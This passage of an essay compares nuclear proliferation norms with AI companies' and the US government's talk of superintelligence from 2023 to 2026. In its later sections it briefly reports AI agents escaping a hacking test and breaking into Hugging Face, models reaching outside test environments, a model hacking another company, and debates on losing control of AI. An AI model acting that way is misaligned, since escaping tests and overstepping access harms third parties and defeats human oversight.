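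Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968, when it still lacked a plant to extract plutonium and a supply of heavy water for its reactors. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that it could have had weapons within a few years. He gives several reasons for abandoning the plans, including stronger international norms, public opposition and American pressure, and in his later article he gives much of the credit to Erlander's patience. These causes coincided, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

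Sweden gave up the bomb even though its scientists, unlike the Göttingen eighteen, kept working on weapons design, so refusal by scientists does not explain the outcome. Open argument probably helped, because the bomb's advocates had to make their case in public for years while their opponents organized.

### France, February 1960

The French project developed more quietly, under a series of short-lived governments and a few discreet officials. France's plan to test in the Sahara was public by November 1959, when the United Nations General Assembly asked France not to carry it out. France tested anyway on 13 February 1960, and de Gaulle, by then president, sent a message that began "Hurrah for France!" and declared the country stronger and prouder since that morning.

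De Gaulle offered no excuse for the test and felt he needed none. Most of his critics were abroad. Morocco recalled its ambassador and Ghana froze French assets, largely because fallout from a colonial power's bomb would drift over Africa. The protests did not stop the program, and France tested again on 1 April. The bomb improved de Gaulle's position among the powers whose opinion mattered most to him.

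Scholars have often treated France as the typical case of a country that built the bomb for prestige. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) disputes this and argues that security and domestic politics mattered as well. France faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and had reason to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Paris. But a security motive did not require de Gaulle to cheer the first French test in 1960. His message is evidence that a leader could then expect applause at home for acquiring the bomb, even six years after Castle Bravo.

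### From prestige to pariah

Informed people at the time expected many more countries to build the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make one had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had already tested a nuclear weapon promised not to help others get one. The other signatories promised not to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The armed states also agreed to negotiate toward disarmament, with no deadline. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out, and inspectors could examine only what governments chose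 to declare.

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, gives this treaty a large role. He argues that states may build the bomb because they face a military threat, because it serves domestic interests such as those of scientists and the armed forces, or because it symbolizes a modern and important state. On this last explanation, the meaning of the symbol can change. Building the bomb associated a country with the great powers in the early 1960s, but after the treaty it associated a country with pariahs such as Iraq and North Korea, and countries gained respectability by belonging to the treaty instead.

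Ukraine, one of his main examples, inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up. Officials who favored the treaty argued that joining would set the country apart from "rogue states", according to an article in The Generation. But Ukraine also received economic aid and security assurances in exchange, so the case does not show that the stigma alone was enough.

Changes in how governments talked are better evidence for Sagan. India called its 1974 nuclear explosion "peaceful", and South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them before telling anyone. Neither was as open as de Gaulle, and Finnemore and Sikkink's argument implies that a government that makes excuses expects disapproval. But governments also hide nuclear programs to avoid sanctions and air strikes, and Israel was already hiding its program before the treaty existed. The change was also incomplete, since crowds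 in India and Pakistan celebrated in the streets when their governments openly tested weapons in 1998.

The rival explanations for why few countries built the bomb are strong. The United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies on the understanding that those allies would not build one. After India's test, suppliers of nuclear technology agreed on lists of exports that required inspection, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Governments that persisted faced sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud accepts all of this but thinks the norm against building bombs may have mattered more, since most countries that could have built one never wanted one. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues instead that norms and domestic politics influence decisions but depend on how safe a state feels.

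In Sweden and West Germany the main restraints were in place before the 1968 treaty. By 1960 Washington had decided to oppose a Swedish bomb, and by the early 1960s the allies had blocked a German one. The treaty mostly confirmed these outcomes. The norm may better explain why neither country reopened the question in the following decades, when the old debates could easily have revived. Sagan claims only that each of his explanations fits some cases well and others poorly. He also points out that two remedies conflict, because an American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons reassures the ally but weakens the norm by implying that the weapons are useful.

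The stigma fell almost entirely on newcomers. No rule like the one the advisory committee proposed in 1949 ever bound the countries that already had the bomb, and when the Cold War ended the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. France, which tested its first bomb under de Gaulle in 1960, joined in 1992 as one of the five recognized nuclear powers.

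## Companies that name superintelligence as their goal, 2023–2026

On 22 May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised the main objection to their own project. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and then explained why they meant to build superintelligence anyway. Truman, by contrast, left out the moral objection to the hydrogen bomb when he announced the program in 1950.

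### The builders' warnings

The three men described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The men wanted an international agency to inspect the most capable AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It would be like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* speech.

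OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" gave two reasons for building the technology. The first was that it would lead to a much better world. The second was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The post argued that because the benefits were huge, the cost fell every year and more groups were joining in, a halt would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

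The second reason fits poorly with their own proposals. They hoped an agency could police the largest projects by tracking computing power and energy use, and suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Inspectors who could enforce that limit could presumably enforce a ban, at least for a time. The argument is stronger over the long run, if costs fall so far that a project no longer needs a conspicuous data center. Gordon Dean had made a similar case for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

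Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei, but not Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The statement contained no commitments and did not mention superintelligence or a pause.

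OpenAI was more specific on 5 July 2023, when Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and could arrive within the decade. They admitted that nobody knew how to control it. Developers trained AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, and people would not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it to work on the problem. It promised the project 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. It disbanded the team within a year, after Sutskever and Leike, who led it, left in May 2024.

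The AI leaders warned the public that their own product might cause a catastrophe nobody had ordered, and they kept developing it. No leader in the nuclear episodes did quite the same. Eisenhower called atomic war too horrible to endure, but he was describing a war that governments would choose. Oppenheimer's committee opposed the hydrogen bomb in secret, and the Göttingen scientists refused to work on nuclear weapons.

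Some leaders of these companies had warned of superintelligence's dangers for years. In 2015 Altman thought that nothing was more likely to end the human race, according to the technology newsletter Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about how people might lose control of AI or an autocrat might seize control of it. That September, several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. By then employees and chief executives at several companies were also calling for slower AI development.

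### From danger to company purpose

In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). The company began its founding statement with "Superintelligence is within reach" and promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

The founders presented the goal as a technical problem and defended only the design of the company, which they said would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not say what they would do if safety fell behind. They also did not say what the danger was, though Sutskever had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI a year earlier.

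Altman's language changed in a similar way. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*). Three thousand days from then would end in late 2032. In December he predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people thought, that it would "matter much less", and that superintelligence would come long after it, according to TIME.

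In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". He conceded that this "sounds like science fiction right now", and he mentioned a need for great care. Later that month, rumors spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and Altman told his followers to calm down, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

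In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, Altman (2025) wrote of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." He said the takeoff had started and was much less weird than one might expect, because people quickly got used to each new wonder. He proposed that developers first solve alignment, which he defined as getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gave social media feeds that keep people scrolling as an example of misaligned AI. He expected some things to "go really wrong" and society to adapt.

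Altman also promised "intelligence too cheap to meter", echoing Lewis Strauss's 1954 prediction that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. The essay's tone also resembles the nuclear talk of the 1950s. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! described the essay as an attempt to persuade, starting with a title that made the change sound manageable and "even mundane". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was reassuring people about something that would go badly by default.

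On OpenAI's tenth anniversary in December 2025, Altman wrote that in ten more years the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence". OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) praises the world for doing a good job so far of limiting AI's downsides. None of these three essays mentions extinction. The company still warned about particular models. In August 2026 it announced that a model called Astra might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and it paused some internal work with the model, according to Platformer.

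Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to classify because their leaders tend to use other terms. Hassabis usually talks about AGI. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That is close to superintelligence, so the terms a company uses are a poor guide to its ambitions.

### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He controls Meta as its founder, so he had unusual power to act on what he said.

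Zuckerberg responded to the objection that AI would take people's work and leave them dependent. He attributed that future to unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and let humanity "live on a dole of its output", and said Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own. He spent a couple of sentences on safety, acknowledging "novel" concerns and promising care about which models to release openly.

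The adjective "personal" makes superintelligence sound smaller, much as "tactical" did for nuclear weapons. In a later essay Zuckerberg's examples of what his AI agent does for him include planning the recipes that he and his daughter bake at weekends. An assistant like that is a long way from a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. (In September 2026 the Trump administration stretched the word further, adopting "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.)

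In July 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question of the age "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Campaigners for a ban, however, want governments to decide whether it should exist. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he expanded the op-ed into an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which came out on 10 August, days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

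This time he addressed the warnings directly. He was surprised that so much of the talk from AI developers was "filled with doom", and he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would end most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. That is a fair question for Altman and Amodei, who usually answer that somebody will build it anyway.

Zuckerberg proposed a balance of power as the answer to the danger. He argued that because people disagree about values, no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he said, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concluded that spreading superintelligence as widely as possible was safest. He thought the most dangerous course was for a company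 to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

The argument is weak where he discusses AI that improves itself. He conceded that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else while using a fraction of the world's computing capacity. At that rate, a system running on 5 percent of the world's capacity would outweigh the other 95 percent by about five to one, unless others quickly copied its methods. His remedy was for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But against a five-to-one advantage, more data centers would help only if they were enormous.

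He also reasoned that once billions of people used and scrutinized personal agents, developers would "by definition" have solved alignment, because nobody would trust an agent that worked against them. Social media feeds, Altman's example from the year before, are a good counterexample. Billions of people use these feeds, including Meta's, which Altman considers misaligned with what their users want in the long run.

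### Alibaba

According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, by the newsletter writer afraw (2025), Chinese technology executives had usually preferred phrases such as "inclusive AI" and rarely discussed machines surpassing humans. But on 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, devoted his keynote at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou to the path toward "ASI", or artificial superintelligence.

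Alibaba's CEO, Wu, said AGI seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. In the translated transcript, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he describes three stages. AI first learned from humans by absorbing their written knowledge, and it is now learning to act for them by using tools. In the third stage, it will surpass them by learning from raw data about the physical world and improving its own training. Wu asked how people would coexist with such a system and said Alibaba was optimistic, citing programmers who give an instruction and have finished software the next morning. He did not warn of catastrophe or seem to expect a moral objection.

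Five days later Alibaba (2025) published an English summary of the conference that mentioned neither ASI nor superintelligence. It presented Wu's announcement as an investment program and a plan to make Alibaba's Qwen models the "operating system of the AI era". The company may have thought foreign business customers cared more about cloud services. Alibaba had not abandoned the goal, and Wu took it up again the next year.

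In September 2026 Wu told the same conference that machines did less than 3 percent as much thinking as humans but would one day do 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) also reported this forecast. Li Xinma (2026), writing for the Chinese site DoNews, noted that machine thinking could therefore grow tens of thousands of times, which was in effect Wu's estimate of the market. Wu described self-improving AI as the path to superintelligence, and Alibaba planned much larger versions of Qwen as steps toward it.

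### Why they say it

Only OpenAI's 2023 posts defended building superintelligence against the charge that it might kill everyone. By the test that Finnemore and Sikkink apply to American land mines in Korea, this defense suggests that OpenAI already expected moral disapproval from people whose opinion it cared about. In 2025 Altman was answering disbelief and Zuckerberg was answering fears about jobs. So the companies became more explicit about the goal while making less effort to justify it, until Zuckerberg returned to the warnings in 2026 to reject them.

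Recruitment explains some of this, because a grand purpose helps a company compete for people who could get rich anywhere in the industry. The superalignment post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and Safe Superintelligence's statement was largely a job advertisement, offering engineers "an opportunity to do your life's work". Zuckerberg's 2025 letter followed a round of hiring in which Meta offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to VentureBeat.

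Investors often heard these statements too. In May 2023 Brockman talked about superintelligence at a conference that Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, held with a venture capital firm, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023). Zuckerberg's letter appeared on the same day as Meta's quarterly results, and the shares soared, according to Gerut's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations* (2025). The letter may have had little to do with the rise, since the results beat expectations. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) found that Zuckerberg's 2026 essay used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentioned advertising, which had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The blogger Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay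 "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

In the essay, Zuckerberg also offered the government early copies of models still in training, and argued that delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to the country's lead. Platformer points out that his proposals suited Meta's business. They would speed up data center construction, ease restrictions on training data and protect companies that train their models on the output of other companies' models.

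Self-interest does not show that the forecasts are insincere. Altman was afraid of superintelligence in 2015, years before OpenAI had anything to sell. OpenAI's dates have also stayed fairly steady. In its 2023 superalignment post, the company wrote that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and in his 2025 anniversary post, Altman called it almost certain by 2035. A company only seeking attention would probably have changed its dates more. Altman and the others seem to believe that they can build superintelligence, but their commercial interests influence when they talk about it and how dangerous they make it sound.

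### Myth or marketing

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, calls warnings about superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". He argues that company leaders who keep catastrophe at the center of public debate can pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that calls for huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, he says, governments write rules for hypothetical future systems and neglect present harms, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

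OpenAI's 2023 proposal partly supports O'Sullivan's account. It would have put the strictest rules on systems that did not yet exist, and it asked governments to spare less capable ones from licenses and audits. It described the risks of the AI then on sale as about the same as those of other internet technologies. But an agency that could restrict OpenAI's most valuable future product would hardly have been light regulation. O'Sullivan's account also doesn't easily explain Alibaba and Meta, which raised or spent enormous sums without predicting doom, or Altman, who stopped writing about extinction just as he put superintelligence at the center of OpenAI's identity. If fear were the main selling point, Altman would have had reason to keep using it.

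Newport agrees with O'Sullivan that superintelligence is a myth, but he thinks the builders believe in it. Late in 2025 he criticized people in AI safety circles, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would doom humanity. Newport compared such warnings to a lecture on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone knew how to clone one. He wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that after ChatGPT, people who had long asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived began to ask what would happen when it did. They expected AI to build ever better AI, he wrote, but nobody knew how to make it design advanced computer systems on its own, and the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations.

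Events in 2026 contradicted that last argument. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training for more than a month without human involvement, designing experiments and finding its own weaknesses over 33 rounds of improvement. It also adapted software to a kind of chip it had never encountered, nearly doubling the chip's output, and spent over 60 hours redesigning a chip component to take up 42 percent less space, as Li reported. In August, an unreleased Anthropic model made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, at the request of an employee with no formal mathematical training, according to Platformer.

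By September 2026, Newport still held that larger language models would not become superintelligent and that many key innovations were missing, but he now stressed the harm done by people pursuing superintelligence. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport blamed reckless experiments by a company that saw the test as a milestone toward superintelligence. He acknowledged that OpenAI's hopes for a stock market listing might have played a part, but his sources had persuaded him that belief in superintelligence drove most of the irresponsible behavior.

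## The US government adopts the words "Super Intelligence"

In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, asked lawmakers for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This was two months before Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence. The commission defined AGI as AI that matches people in every cognitive domain and would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to approve multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give AI its highest priority rating so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

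The commissioners cited competition with China to justify the program, much as Gordon Dean had cited the Soviet Union in arguing for the hydrogen bomb. Unlike Dean, who helped run the agency that would build the bomb, they could only advise.

### Dominance as the goal

President Donald Trump set a broader goal. Three days after taking office in January 2025, he signed an order, Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that made American dominance in AI national policy, and he directed his staff to write a plan for it. The administration published America's AI Action Plan that July, with the stated goal to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to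 remove onerous regulations, though the plan also recommended research on how to control advanced AI systems.

Dominance is a relative aim. The administration wanted American AI to stay ahead of everyone else's and did not commit itself to building superintelligence.

The closest official echo of the commission's proposal came in November 2025, when Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compared a new national effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The program had a different purpose from the one the commission proposed. The order directed the energy secretary to build a computing platform for scientific research, using the national laboratories' supercomputers.

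### Trump's objection to "artificial"

When Trump launched the Action Plan in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence" because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius". The journalist Justin Hendrix traces what followed in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). That December, Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. On 19 September 2026, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, about "superior", "extreme" and "supreme".

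Three days later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents, and he hoped the world's, would now use "Super Intelligence", which he called "much more accurate". "Let's see if I have any power," he said. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't." He also argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then ran another online poll, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. He cited no other consultation when he made the name official.

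### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 29 September, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and must "not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies. Regulations, contracts and grants already in force keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

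Trump gave two reasons in the order, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both at length. His first was that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence, and do more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking. (John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College.) His second was closer to advertising, since he wanted the government's vocabulary to reflect the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for Americans. He wrote that improving systems "increasingly represent" a new era of "Super Intelligence", but he set no threshold for when that era begins.

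The legal definition did not change. The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Spam filters and film recommendation software both fit that definition. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who works on AI governance, describes the immediate change as linguistic. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organizations may now have to manage two vocabularies for the same systems.

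Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact the proposal, so the existing definition still applied in early December.

Agencies had no deadline for switching to the new name. On 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used the new name, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracked federal pages. By 29 October the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) also referred to the Biden administration's "SI policies", a phrase that administration never used.

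Other departments mixed the terms. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. On 13 November, with flights halted across the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether the fault might be related to AI. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied.

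### The accord of the same day

On 29 September Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate document from the order, with six executives. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

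Companies that train and deploy the most capable models agreed to four layers of control. First, they would monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team would check that these controls worked. Third, an independent auditor would assess them. Fourth, a committee of the company's board would oversee everyone involved. The clause on hacking clearly came from disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments.

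The voluntary accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance also presented cooperation with the companies as preferable to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories did not rule out writing the measures into law later.

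The accord set no deadlines. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence. On 3 December, two months after the signing, the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor before anyone had settled the standards the auditor should apply.

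Despite its title, the accord is about how the companies supervise their models. It doesn't commit them to build superintelligence or to refrain from building it.

### One word for two things

Trump's remarks that autumn are hard to use as evidence about superintelligence because he used the term so broadly. "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," he said when discussing America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services. He expected a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. On 6 November he wrote on Truth Social that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to become rich from it. If he meant AI in general, that was an ordinary pro-business position, and quoting it as an endorsement of building machines that far exceed the best humans would be a mistake.

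Some of Trump's remarks touch on the danger. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position". On 4 December, according to Giella, he praised the name again but then said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and urged a little care. He may have been joking, and he did not explain what care would involve. OpenAI's leaders described the risk of extinction in 2023 and defended building superintelligence anyway. Trump has not had to give such a defense, because he has never clearly said that his government intends to build it.

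Technology executives adopted the name quickly. Musk announced that he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Huang defended Trump's reasons in an interview. Zuckerberg used the new name when he presented Meta's third-quarter results, though he had spent more than a year promising "superintelligence" in a stronger sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used the word in that stronger sense too, warning that superintelligence was coming soon, that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems 1,000 times smarter than themselves, and that leaders must not hand society over to AI. An investor would have to judge from context whether a Meta executive meant the company's current products or a possible loss of human control.

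Opponents mostly objected to the vocabulary. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would not call AI "SI" either, except for a large language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Anyone who wants to write rules for superintelligence alone, as the sponsors of several bills in Congress may, needs that distinction between superintelligence and other AI. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the language writer Tony Thorne asked whether technical labels should depend on consensus or decree. He also asked ChatGPT which term it preferred, and its answer included the sensible point that "superintelligence" can make a prediction sound like a description of something that already exists. Trump called people who kept saying "artificial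 intelligence" "the enemy".

### Planning for superintelligence in the strict sense

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has studied defense for the US government since the 1940s, published a strategy paper in September 2026, shortly before Trump's order. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as a future that the country may or may not survive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026).

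The paper recommends keeping options open, because the best policy depends on five things that nobody yet knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI systems could coexist stably
- whether governments could cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether one government could suppress another's AI program

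If danger is close, the country needs time and defenses, but the case for speed is stronger if danger is distant. Acting alone may be sensible if one country can gain a decisive lead and the United States can keep it.

A RAND paper describes seven possible strategies. The United States could seek dominance and suppress other countries' programs, or develop safe superintelligence together with China. It could prepare for shocks through voluntary commitments and independent testing, similar to those in the White House accord. It could seek a moratorium, with a verifiable global halt above certain thresholds. Under what the paper calls deterrence, it would halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary. If everything else failed, it could build isolated, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive. It could also accelerate, relying on markets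 and competition to produce safety as a byproduct.

Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He has an interest in how Washington treats his company, but his description fits the Action Plan's emphasis on removing regulations. RAND does not make policy, so its paper shows only that people close to the government take a ban seriously enough to analyze it. Kratsios told the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech that he opposed new international governance structures that might constrain innovation. A verified global halt would need such structures.

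Trump has described President Xi Jinping as "all in to SI", but official Chinese statements are more cautious. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

### A comparison with conventionalization

Like Trump, Eisenhower and Dulles tried to change how people categorized a technology. Both campaigns appealed to accuracy. Dulles called the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a "false distinction", and Trump calls "Super Intelligence" a "much more accurate" name.

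Eisenhower wanted people to put a frightening weapon in the same class as bullets, whereas Trump gave spam filters and government websites a name that researchers had reserved for something far more powerful. A government trying to calm a nervous public would be unlikely to have chosen the word "super", because campaigners already used "superintelligence" for the technology they wanted governments to prohibit.

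Using one name for all AI could still make a norm against superintelligence harder to form. The nuclear taboo depends on a bright line around all nuclear weapons, but a rule against superintelligence would need a line within AI, and people would need a word for the systems beyond it. When Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called that week for a ban on superintelligence, he meant a particular kind of future system, but in the administration's vocabulary he was asking for a ban on all AI. The name may also become boring, as the White House has already attached it to a competition for children. These effects are guesses, and they could occur even if nobody intended them.

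The campaigns also differed in how closely changes in language matched changes in policy. Under Eisenhower, the armed forces planned and budgeted for nuclear use before the public had accepted it. Trump's order immediately changed the public vocabulary but did not change the law or earlier regulations. Dulles needed public opinion to shift before the United States could use its nuclear weapons, whereas no AI program depends on Americans adopting the term "SI".

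Evidence about Trump's motive comes mostly from his public remarks. He objected to the word "artificial" in July 2025, 14 months before the order, so his dislike of it is probably sincere. He had also ordered new names for the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense. Hendrix connects the new name to Trump's wish to look dominant, which fits the Action Plan's language.

Politico reported a more strategic motive, describing the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The timing fits, because Trump signed the order on the same day as an accord that responded to a series of safety failures. This motive cannot explain why he disliked the old name in 2025, but it may help explain why he issued the order when he did. Historians have the minutes of closed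 meetings about conventionalization, but no comparable record of the discussions behind Trump's order has become public.

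## Objections to building superintelligence and how the builders answered, 2025–2026

Eleven months before Trump renamed AI, campaigners asked governments to ban what researchers had long called superintelligence. Objections increased over the following year, many of them from people who worked for the companies building it.

Some objectors want nobody ever to build superintelligence. Others want governments to ban it until scientists and the public agree that it can go ahead. Still others expect companies to build it and want them to do so more slowly. A chief executive can agree with this last group without giving up the goal, so one who "agrees with the critics" may have conceded very little.

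### The October 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

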